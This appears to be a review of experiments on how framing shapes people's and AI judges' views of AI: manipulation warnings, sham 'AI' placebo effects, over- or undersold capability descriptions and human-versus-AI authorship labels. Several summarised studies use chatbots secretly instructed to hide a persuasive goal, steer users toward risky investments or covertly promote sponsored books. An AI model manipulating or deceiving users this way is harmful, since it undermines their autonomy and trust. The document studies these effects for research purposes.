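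They do show, though, that a description can change beliefs about more than the trait it mentions. Reading that Corion was sentient raised its rating for autonomy by about 37 points in the second experiment, even though the text was about feelings. Reading about this one assistant also changed opinions of AI in general. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy (by 0.28 standard deviations in the first). Describing it as sentient did so in the second experiment but not in the third or fourth, where people also read whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only about sentience assumed Corion was autonomous too, and that this assumption, rather than the sentience itself, worried them. Similarly, telling people that a chatbot "cares about you" may lead them to believe that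 it has feelings, remembers them or is supervised by therapists, and a question about caring alone would not measure those beliefs.

### Warnings about manipulation

More recent experiments use chatbots that are actually set up to influence people, and warn only some participants about this. The chatbot gets the same instructions in both groups.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest modern test of telling participants that an AI is manipulative. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a GPT-5.6 chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to hide its persuasive goal. Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without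 a notice, 13.1 with the label and only 6.3 with the instructions. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

Participants who saw the instructions also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100 and 0.62 points more manipulative out of 7 than those who saw only the label. These differences are modest, given that the instructions told the chatbot to deceive the participants.

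A much vaguer warning can have a similar effect on persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models sometimes have motives beyond giving accurate information and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Grok 4.5, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37 to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. The absolute reduction was small, about 2 points out of 100, because the chatbots did not change people's views much even without a warning.

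Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. The 2023 experiment measured trust in the particular chatbot instead. People may well become suspicious of one conversation without changing their general opinion of AI.

Some of the apparent protection may be a demand effect. People who have just read that an AI will try to persuade them can probably guess what the study is about, and may not want to look gullible. Moving a slider back towards its starting position has no consequences for them. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment did include a decision about which of two charities should receive $100, but they averaged it with four opinion questions, so the result doesn't show whether the warning affected the donation decision. Either way, researchers measuring how persuasive a chatbot is should word consent forms carefully, because telling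 participants that the AI may try to influence them could halve the effect.

Warnings during the conversation seem to have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging them towards risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants got a notice that it could be manipulative, and labels then marked the replies in which it used a manipulative tactic. People who got the warnings moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

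Ratings of the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7, about twice the drop in trust that the manipulative statement caused in 2023. Besides setting a belief, the labels pointed to the exact phrase and explained the trick, so part of the effect comes from evidence that an ordinary priming statement would not give. Ratings of the chatbot's ability also fell, by about half a standard deviation, although the labels were about its honesty. When evaluators ask people whether a model is capable, the answers may therefore partly reflect whether people like its motives.

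Timing may matter as well. After the conversations, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. People who had chatted without warnings lowered their opinion of its advice, but still rated it higher than people who had known this during the conversation.

Warnings do not always work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those books, 61.2% of people picked one. When people also got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes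 a drop of up to about 12 percentage points, but halving the chatbot's influence would have required a drop of about 21.

This warning may have done so little for several reasons. People were choosing something they could keep rather than reporting an opinion, so they had less to gain from looking independent. A sponsored book may also be a good book, whereas the political chatbots mostly argued against what people already thought. And shoppers see sponsored products all the time, so the label may not have suggested a bad motive. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these reasons matters most. Testing the same warning with both a slider and a real choice as outcomes would help.

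Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, once before explaining the study and once after. In the groups where a chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points after the explanation, compared with about 1 point among people who had used an ordinary search page. The drop in the chatbot groups was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels all along.

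## Telling participants how capable the AI is

People can partly check how capable an AI is by using it, whereas they can't easily check what it intends. The effect of a misleading description of its ability might therefore wear off quickly. The effect could also last if people who expect more go on to rate the AI more highly, or even do better work with it. In most experiments so far, people expected to do better with an AI that did nothing, and in some they still believed afterwards that they had. The evidence that they actually did better is weak.

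### What people expect beforehand

Kosch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words, with 45 seconds for each. In their first experiment, one group heard that nothing would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles. Another heard that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A third heard that an AI would watch them through their webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and pick puzzles to suit. In reality, every group got the same 20 words in random order. Everyone had read about all three arrangements before learning which one they would get, so the first group knew that others had been promised adjusted puzzles.

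The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255. Most of those excluded had failed questions about the instructions. The group with the supposed error-based system expected to do better than the group without help (p = 0.001). The webcam AI had a much more impressive description but did not clearly raise expectations (p = 0.09). A Bayesian test favoured neither an effect nor its absence, so the webcam AI's effect on expectations remains unclear.

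For the second experiment, the researchers kept only the webcam AI and recruited 100 new people, of whom they analysed 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the AI supposedly running and 40 without it. This time people clearly expected to do better with the AI, predicting on average that they would solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without. The same sham may have worked better here because people were comparing two attempts of their own, whereas in the first experiment they had to guess how strangers in the other groups would do.

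The computer mouse experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, also had each of its 28 students try every version. They clicked on targets with the same office mouse, described as an ordinary mouse, as one with predictive AI that smoothed and sped up the cursor, or as one with AI that used signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the AI seem real. Before each round, the students rated how well they would do compared with the other versions. Their ratings averaged 3.61 out of 7 for the ordinary mouse, 5.57 for the predictive AI and 5.64 for the biosensor. Part of this gap comes from the question itself, because anyone who thought the AI would help at all had to rate the ordinary mouse lower.

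### Trying to lower expectations

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to produce a nocebo effect. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told participants that an AI would adjust the pace of a task to their stress. Of the 64 people in the analysis, 31 read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other 33 read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. Everyone then did the task both with the AI supposedly on and with it supposedly off, although there was no AI.

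Both groups thought they did better with the AI on. On average across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description of the AI made no clear difference to these estimates. Kloft and colleagues call this an "AI performance bias" and conclude that the placebo effect persists despite negative descriptions.

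"Robust" is too strong for these data. On a seven-point question about whether they did better with the AI, people who had read the negative description averaged about half a point lower. The 95% interval runs from one point lower to slightly higher, so the experiment doesn't exclude a substantial effect. The statistical model's coefficients also suggest that the description may have had more effect after the task than before it. The estimated ratings fell from about 4.6 to 3.9 for people who had read the negative description, and from about 4.8 to 4.7 for the other group. Perhaps people who had been warned gave up their hopes more readily once they saw nothing happening. These estimates are too uncertain to settle whether the description mattered.

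An online replication recruited 95 people and analysed 90. They read only the negative description and said how they expected to do, without doing the task. About half of them had to answer every question about the description correctly before they could continue. These are their expectations:

| Expectation with the AI, compared with no AI | No need to pass the questions | Had to pass the questions |
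|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (4 = no difference, out of 7) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (50 = no difference, out of 100) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

Making sure people understood the warning cut their optimism roughly in half on the first two measures and removed nearly all of it on the third. So some of the resistance to bad news in the replication came from people who had not read it properly. The replication also had no group with a positive or neutral description, so it can't show that the negative description had no effect. It does show that many people stay mildly optimistic after reading that an AI will make them worse.

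Their explanations help show why. The researchers sorted 180 comments and found only 13 in which participants expected the AI to get in the way. In far more, participants described it as an assistant that would naturally make the task easier. These people seem to have trusted their existing beliefs about AI over the description they were given. If a sham AI raises expectations even when its description is bad, evaluators can't rely on a modest introduction to make participants' expectations neutral.

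But some negative descriptions do work. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people who saw an accurate page of capability scores rated their model's intelligence at 5.33 out of 7 before using it. A page that oversold the model added only 0.13 points to this (p = 0.53), while one that undersold it took away 0.54 (p = 0.007). (The paper's procedure section puts this survey before the page, in which case the page couldn't have affected it. That is probably a slip, since other parts of the paper give the opposite order.)

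This result probably differs from Kloft and colleagues' because people already know that older models are weaker, so they easily believe a page saying that they have an old one. An AI assistant that makes its users perform worse is a much stranger idea, and someone who reads about one may assume that the developers have since fixed the problem or that it happened to other people.

### Ratings after use

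In both of Kosch and colleagues' experiments, the systems that had raised expectations also got better ratings afterwards. The group with the supposed error-based system still rated their own performance higher than the group without help rated theirs (p = 0.022). In the second experiment, the webcam AI was still rated higher, although the effect size (a correlation) fell from 0.64 before the puzzles to 0.45 after them.

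People in the first experiment also believed they had seen the system working. On a scale from 5 to 35, the error-based group rated how well the puzzles followed their performance at 23.5, against 17.4 in the group without help. The webcam group reported more adaptation to their stress (19.1 against 15.1). The words had three to eight letters and came in random order, so an easy one would often follow a mistake, and someone who expected help could take that as proof that the system was helping.

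But when Kosch and colleagues measured workload with a standard questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task was, they found no significant difference in either experiment. In the second, people reported slightly more workload with the sham (71.8 against 66.8, p = 0.07).

Kloft and colleagues also found that participants' judgments of the AI depended on how they were asked. After the letter task, people still tended to think they had got more answers right with the AI on. The speed advantage they estimated had shrunk from 62 to 55, on a scale where 50 means no difference. But when asked in a questionnaire whether the AI had improved their performance, both groups averaged about 4 out of 7, the neutral point. Workload did not change, and neither did participants' sweating, which the researchers used as a measure of arousal.

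With the computer mouse, the effect of the description mostly stopped at expectations. These are the average ratings after use, both out of 100:

| Description of the mouse | Workload | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 83.2 |
| Predictive AI | 37.6 | 82.7 |
| Biosensor AI | 35.7 | 73.3 |

Usability fell by ten points under the biosensor description. A standard analysis of variance finds a significant difference between the three descriptions (p = 0.02), but a test that doesn't assume normally distributed scores doesn't find one (p = 0.10). Even if the drop is real, the sham sensor may have caused it rather than the belief. Students in that condition had to keep their left hand on the sensor, and one said they had to concentrate on the hand.

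A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate effect on these ratings. The reported averages and test statistics imply that the predictive AI description could have lowered usability by about 8 points or raised it by about 7. A placebo effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the average for patients' own reports in the 2010 medical review, would be about 5 points on this scale, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

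In interviews, students described the predictive mouse as smoother and faster, and one enjoyed not having to make such large hand movements. Nobody suspected a deception. They may have felt a benefit that the questionnaires missed, but they may also have been polite because the study supervisor had read them the description of the AI.

In Klesel and Messer (2026), *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, 365 British participants chose between two versions of a fictional chatbot, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw energy labels, with a poor F for the five-star version and a good B for the three-star one. Among those who saw no energy labels, 4.7% chose the three-star version, compared with 39.3% of those who did.

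Among the 173 people who saw energy labels, those who picked the three-star version were less satisfied with their version than the rest (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Both groups sent about the same number of prompts, of similar length. Klesel and Messer call the lower ratings a placebo effect (strictly, it would be a nocebo effect).

The comparison can't establish that, because people chose their own version. Someone who gives up two stars to save energy may care more about the environment and think less of AI in general, and would then give lower ratings whatever the label said. Chance decided who saw energy labels, so it would be better to compare everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't. The labels moved about a third of people to the three-star version, so lower average ratings among everyone who saw them would suggest that the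 stars mattered, unless the energy labels themselves lowered the ratings. Assigning people to one version or the other would be better still.

### Whether people rate the pitch

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito and colleagues make the boldest claim about ratings, that ratings after use reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself. But they test only both the gap between the oversold and undersold groups before use and the change in ratings, not the gap they say remained after use.

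The change in people's ratings doesn't show how large a gap remains between them after they use the model. Suppose two people use the same model and both end up rating its intelligence at 5. One read an inflated description and started at 5.5, so their rating falls by 0.5. The other read a modest description and started at 4.8, so theirs rises by 0.2. Ratings fall for the oversold model and rise for the undersold one, as Morabito and colleagues report, yet in this example the description has no effect on the final ratings.

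Comparing the groups' final ratings wouldn't settle the matter either, because the groups used different models. Each family had a weak, a middling and a strong model, and nobody can oversell the strongest or undersell the weakest. Two thirds of the oversold group therefore used a weak model and the rest a middling one, while two thirds of the undersold group used a strong model and the rest a middling one. A fair test would compare the final ratings of people who used the same model after reading different descriptions. The study collected the data for this comparison, but the paper does not report the result.

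The same imbalance affects the finding that people with oversold models sent more and shorter messages. The paper compares the groups' averages without adjusting for which model each person used. Some people may have sent short, repeated requests because a weak model kept giving them poor acronyms, and would have done so however the model was described.

Morabito and colleagues also asked people after each task whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The answers predicted changes in ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence fairly well (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), while the quality of people's finished work did not (−0.01 and 0.11). The researchers see this as evidence that experience, rather than output, drives impressions. They argue that the expectation question and the ratings are distinct measures because people answered them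 at different times and on different scales.

The measures still overlap a great deal in meaning. Subtracting a participant's first rating of a model from their last indirectly measures whether the model exceeded their expectations, which is what the other measure asks them to report. A correlation between the two is therefore to be expected, and it doesn't show what made the model seem better or worse than expected.

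People may have taken quality into account even though the result for it was weak. Good work should raise someone's opinion of a model only if they expected worse, so a person who reads that a model is excellent and then produces excellent work with it has no reason to change their rating. Quality should predict the final rating, or the change in rating after accounting for what the description led people to expect, but the paper includes neither analysis. The measure of quality was also noisy, since the AI judge agreed only loosely with human raters, and noise weakens correlations.

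The study shows that descriptions of the AI affect people's first impressions and that people revise those impressions as they use it. The study does not establish how much of the description's effect remains after three tasks.

### When high expectations disappoint

High expectations can also lower ratings. The players who saw good reviews of a bad video game rated it lower than players who expected less, and people who had read that the old chatbot ELIZA cared about them reported more frustration with it.

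A fall in ratings during a study is not enough to show that the description of the AI led to disappointment. In Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, people's ratings of their own performance dropped from 4.12 before the puzzles to 2.93 after them. The drop was about the same in all three groups, including the one that expected no help, probably because people found the puzzles harder than they had expected. The group with the highest expectations still gave the highest ratings at the end, so a company that measured only the fall would wrongly conclude that the description had disappointed people when it was still raising their ratings.

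Morabito and colleagues' results are weak evidence that overselling a model leads to disappointment. On the acronym task, people with undersold models were more likely to say that the model had exceeded their expectations, averaging 2.37 on a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded), against 2.06 for people with oversold models. But the undersold group also had better models on average, and people with accurately described models gave the lowest ratings, averaging 1.98, which overselling can't explain. On the other two tasks, the groups did not differ significantly.

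The biosensor mouse's low usability score might reflect disappointment, because that version came with the most elaborate story, but the awkward hand position explains the score equally well. Klesel and Messer's result suggests the opposite effect, since the chatbot introduced with more modest claims received lower ratings.

The clearest backlashes involved products that were obviously bad. That makes sense, because someone with high hopes can overlook a small shortfall or explain it away, but an unenjoyable game or a chatbot that keeps missing the point is hard to ignore. Current chatbots rarely fail that plainly in a short test. They may when someone relies on an oversold model for months of real work, but none of these experiments covered that situation.

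### Performance on the task

People who try harder or feel more confident with an AI could do better even if the AI does nothing. Kosch and colleagues found no sign of this in their averages. In the first experiment, people solved 70.6% of the puzzles without help, 71.1% with the supposed error-based system and 67.6% with the webcam AI. In the second, they solved 61.2% with the webcam AI and 60.8% without it.

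Participants solved about 24.5 of 40 puzzles with the sham and 24.3 without it. They had predicted 24.4 and 21.1, so they were almost exactly right about the sham but underestimated how well they would do without it. The reported statistics are compatible with a true effect between two fewer puzzles and about two and a half more. The experiment therefore rules out the gain of three puzzles that people expected, but not a smaller gain.

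Kosch and colleagues still see partial support for a placebo effect on performance, because people who expected more also solved more. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.40 with the webcam AI, 0.27 with the error-based system and 0.12 without help. In the second, people who expected a larger advantage from the AI tended to get one, with a correlation of 0.28.

This evidence is weak because people weren't assigned their levels of confidence. People who are good at word puzzles tend to expect high scores and get them, which alone would produce a correlation in every group. The difference between 0.40 and 0.12 could also be chance (p is about 0.06). Practice could explain the second experiment's result, since people who used the sham in the second half might have expected to have improved by then, and actually have improved, without any effect from the AI.

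The results for the computer mouse are more precise, because each student made 675 clicks. The researchers measured throughput, which combines speed and accuracy. It is the difficulty of a movement, in bits, divided by the time taken, and movements to smaller or more distant targets are more difficult. Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.60 with the biosensor. Error rates stayed between 8% and 9%.

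Calculations from the reported figures suggest that the biosensor description could have made the students anywhere from about 1% worse to 4% better at pointing. The sample of 28 was therefore big enough to rule out a large change in throughput, though too small to settle much about ratings. The students were all young, nearly all of them studied technical subjects, and they had probably used a mouse for most of their lives, so more confidence could do little to improve their pointing. The result may not carry over to tasks where people can give up, such as hard programming problems.

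### A faster decision

Kloft and colleagues are the only ones to report a clear improvement in performance from a sham AI. In their task, people saw a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. The researchers analysed 58 people, after excluding six who had missed too many letters or got too many wrong. With the AI supposedly on, people took 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Describing the AI positively or negatively made no clear difference.

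To find out what had changed, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often apply to quick choices. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. Someone who has glimpsed a letter may lean towards E, then towards F, and answers once the evidence for one of them is strong enough. The model uses people's response times and mistakes to estimate how fast they gather evidence, how much they need before answering, and how much time they spend on everything else, such as moving a finger.

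People who rush decide on less evidence, so they get faster but make more mistakes. Kloft and colleagues had expected a positive description to cause this, and a negative one to make people slower and more careful. Instead, people seemed to gather evidence faster with the sham AI on, whichever description they were given. They also waited for slightly more evidence before deciding, which would explain how they could be both faster and more accurate. The researchers suggest that the sham made people more confident. People might also have concentrated harder.

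The difference may not be real, however. The statistical analysis allows for differences in people's average speed but assumes that the sham affects everybody equally. It therefore treats some 22,500 key presses as separate evidence, although they came from only 58 people. The reported difference in speed is 0.12 standard deviations. If each person counts once, the p-value is nearly 0.4. The drift-diffusion analysis seems to make the same assumption, so its results are probably less certain than reported. By comparison, people sped up by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the task to the second through practice alone.

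It is also odd that the effect on speed was similar whether or not participants said they had believed in the AI. After the researchers revealed the deception, 27 people said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had had some doubts and 10 said they had not believed in it. Kloft and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the effect is robust, but an effect of expectation ought to be weaker in people who didn't expect anything. Perhaps some participants had believed in the AI but claimed otherwise once they knew about the deception.

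A sham AI might also change how people act without changing how well they do. Kloft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Villa and others in which people with high expectations of AI support took greater risks than other participants. This matters for safety because a user who feels protected may act more boldly even if the AI gives no protection. But the people with high expectations may also have differed in other ways, for example by being more optimistic generally.

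When people use a working AI, the model itself influences the result more than its description does. In Morabito and colleagues' study, moving up one level in the real model, from weak to middling or middling to strong, improved the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations. Moving up one level in the description, from undersold to accurate or accurate to oversold, improved it by 0.14. The 95% interval for the description runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so a modest effect is still possible. The real model mattered for the two writing tasks, but when people tried to reproduce a picture, quality did not differ significantly between models.

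### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree mostly about what happens after people start using the AI:

| Experiment | Expectations | Ratings after use | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | Higher for one of two shams | Higher for the same sham, workload unchanged | No clear change |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Higher | Higher, workload unchanged | No clear change |
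| Kloft and colleagues | Higher under both descriptions | Depends on the question, workload unchanged | Slightly faster, but doubtful |
| *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* | Higher | No reliable change | No clear change |
| Morabito and colleagues | Lower when undersold | No test of the remaining gap | No clear effect of the description |

The wording of the questions probably explains part of this. The lasting effects appear when people compare their performance with the AI to their own or other people's performance without it. People can't observe that difference directly in a single session, so they base their answers on what they were told. None of the sham experiments found a change in workload, perhaps because people can remember whether they felt rushed or frustrated. In the mouse experiment, the students made a comparison before use, but afterwards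 they answered questions only about workload and usability. If they had also said afterwards which version they had done best with, the researchers might have found the same lasting effect as Kosch and colleagues.

Tasks also differ in how easily people can check the AI. Students could see whether the cursor landed on the target and feel how the mouse moved. The supposed adjustments to the word puzzles were much harder to check, because any sequence of easy and hard words could look like the work of an AI. Conversations with a chatbot are probably somewhere in between, because people can tell if an acronym isn't funny but not whether a better model would have found a funnier one.

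The results on performance may not conflict. If a sham AI improves people's scores by 0.12 standard deviations, as Kloft and colleagues' averages suggest, researchers would need about 550 people to do the task both with and without the sham to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The experiments that tested each person in both conditions had 75, 58 and 28 participants. With samples that small, most would find nothing even if the effect were real, and an occasional positive result could just as easily be chance.

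## Telling participants who wrote the text

A one-word source label can change which text people prefer. But if people prefer a story labelled "human" to one labelled "AI", the human story may just be better. To separate the label's effect from the text's quality, researchers have people judge the same texts with no labels, with true labels and with swapped labels.

### Swapping the labels

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected human-written Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. They had GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model rephrase the introductions, summarise the same articles and argue for the same positions. Online workers then made 16,200 choices between a human text and an AI text. This is how often they chose the AI text:

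| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Let q be the share of choices that the AI text would win on quality alone, and let d be the percentage points that the labels add to whichever text is called human. The AI text then wins q − d with true labels and q + d with swapped ones. The average of the two results is q, and half their difference is d. For rephrasing, q is 51.8% and d is 16.6 points. This q is close to the 51.2% that the AI texts won without labels, so the "human" label seems to have helped human and AI texts about equally.

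Published figures for label effects are easy to misread because researchers report them in different ways. Zhu and colleagues report that true labels raised the score of the human rephrasings by 32.9%. This is a relative increase, from 48.8% of choices to 64.8%, which is 16 percentage points. Other researchers report the whole gap between true and swapped labels (2d), which is 33.2 points for rephrasing.

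The workers who saw no labels still had some beliefs about authorship, because they first had to guess which text a human had written. Their guesses were related to their preferences, so some workers may have judged the texts partly by who they thought had written them. But about half of the guesses were wrong for rephrasing and persuasion, and 43% were wrong for summaries, so any advantage from a guess would have gone to human and AI texts almost equally.

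Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions in thirty of those styles, such as the sonnet and Cockney, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version fitted the style better. The unlabelled condition did not mention AI, and people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

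The gap of 13.7 points between true and swapped labels is less than half of what Zhu and colleagues found. This is surprising because the human label also named Queneau and the translator, and a famous author should have made it more attractive. Perhaps people relied less on the labels because they could check the passage for something specific, such as Cockney speech. The question for the rephrased texts, "better in terms of readability", is vaguer, so a label can influence the answer more. This is only a guess, since the two studies also recruited different people.

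In both studies, people had to choose one of two texts of similar quality. A slight preference for human authors can decide a near-tie, so a large change in choices does not mean that people think much less of the AI text.

### Whether people reward humans or penalise AI

When people compare a text labelled "human" with one labelled "AI", their choices can't show whether they are rewarding the human or penalising the AI. To find out, researchers need people to rate texts one at a time, with some raters seeing no label.

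Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. Each participant read one statement about who had written all the comments, or no statement at all. In reality, people had written all of them with help from AI. These are the average ratings out of 5:

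| Stated author | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.87 | 2.40 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 |

Telling participants that the author was an AI made little difference compared with stating no author. Telling them that the author was human raised the rating of bad arguments by almost a full point but had no effect on the rating of good ones. In this study, people seem to have rewarded human authors rather than penalised AI.

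They may have done so by looking less hard for mistakes. Someone who isn't looking for faults will rate sound and faulty arguments about the same, and participants' ratings of the two were much closer under the human label. Participants who read that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished in about 25 minutes rather than 28.

However, people who see no label may suspect that an AI wrote the text. Nahar and colleagues' participants trusted a commenter of unstated origin about as little as an AI (2.83 and 2.93 out of 5, against 3.69 for a human). When they ranked the five kinds of source, 461 of the 505 put "no disclosure" last. If many of them assumed that unlabelled comments came from an AI, comparing these with comments labelled as AI would hide the penalty for AI.

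The effect of a label can also be much smaller. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, had 40 people rate their trust in answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o:

| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Labelling an answer as human raised trust by 0.13 points out of 5 on average, while replacing a human answer with GPT-4o's raised it by 0.23. With true labels, these effects partly cancel out. An evaluator who compared only correctly labelled answers would have found GPT-4o ahead by just 0.11 points, underestimating its answers and missing how much its label lowered trust.

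Even the 0.13 may partly reflect demand characteristics. The instructions said the study was about how people "perceive and trust information from different sources", and each participant saw both labels, so participants could have guessed what the researchers expected.

Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. People looked more often at the label when it said "human" and at the answer when the label said "AI". This fits the idea that people check a text less carefully when they think a human wrote it. It may also help explain why the label mattered much less here than for the faulty news comments. If the health answers were mostly sound, careful readers had few mistakes to find. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the label made no difference for sound comments.

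### Replies meant to comfort

People may have better reasons to care who wrote a text when they want sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply from either an AI or another person. They varied the label separately from the true author. The results were similar to those for the health answers. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had written the reply.

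In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used only AI-written replies but labelled each as written by a human or an AI. Across nine studies, the 6,282 participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The label mattered most for replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care.

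Some participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI, and they also found the replies less empathic. But this suspicion was not randomly assigned, so a disappointing reply may have caused the suspicion.

A sympathetic message from a person shows that somebody took the time to read about the problem and reply, and the recipient may value that as much as the wording. The label effect is therefore not entirely an error here. Whether to show participants the label depends on whether the evaluation should estimate the effect of the wording alone or the effect of the message when the recipient knows who wrote it.

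### Replacing human raters with AI judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model rate or compare texts instead, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". In most experiments, using a model doesn't avoid label effects, even though a model has no pride in human creativity to defend.

Haverals and Martin gave the Queneau comparisons to 13 models as well as to people:

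| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Gap between true and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The percentages again show how often the judges chose GPT-4's version. The labels affected the models about two and a half times as much as they affected people. This may be because the models had no strong preference between the passages, rather than because they give more weight to authorship. Without labels, their choices split almost evenly, and a judge with no strong preference has little besides the label to go on.

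Queneau's fame doesn't explain the models' preference for texts labelled as human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on AI judges with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI". Both times, the effect was about as large as before. They didn't try either set of new labels on people, so his fame may still explain part of the result for human judges.

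In a second study, 14 models each wrote versions of the thirty styles and judged all 14 models' versions. The gap between true and swapped labels was 25.8 points, so the preference isn't limited to GPT-4's writing.

In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) used priming statements rather than authorship labels alone. In two experiments (total sample 1,260), people and models rated suggestions of equal quality higher when the statements gave reason to expect more. Ratings were less accurate when expectations were further from actual quality.

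In *Label Effects*, eight models rated the same kinds of health answers as the human participants did. All eight gave an answer higher trust ratings when it was labelled "human", and the difference was statistically significant for most. The study also tested a meaningless label, "[TAG]", and the models' ratings with it were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label. So the models seem to have lowered their ratings for the AI label rather than raised them for the human label, the opposite of what people did with the faulty news comments.

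The researchers then examined several models whose internal workings are public. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of a text contributes to the next step of processing. The models gave more attention per word or word fragment to the label than to the answer, and more to a human label than to an AI label. But the meaningless label often got the most attention without getting the highest trust, so attention to the label doesn't explain which way the rating moves. The models' ratings were also less certain under the AI label, with the probability spread more evenly over the five possible scores.

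The source of the models' preference is still unknown. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed it in training, including from preference data. This is plausible, since people write many unflattering things about AI art and may also penalise it when they rate responses. But comparing finished models with people can't identify the cause. A better test would compare versions of one model before and after preference training, using the same swapped labels.

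### Why one study found AI judges stable

Nahar and colleagues instead concluded that label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human weakness. They gave their news comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels in how the models rated the comments' logic.

The choice of models can't be the main reason for the disagreement with *Label Effects*, because both studies used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks differ more. In the health study, the models rated 13 statements, including "I trust this information" and "The information is impartial". Knowing the author is relevant to some of these, especially for a judge that can't check the medical facts. In the other study, the models rated how logically accurate a comment was, which they could judge from the comment alone.

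The prompts differ too. In the health study, a line identified the source of "the following answer". In the study of fallacies, the prompt attributed "all comments" to a human or an AI, although the model received only one comment at a time. Such a general statement may influence the model less than a label attached to one answer.

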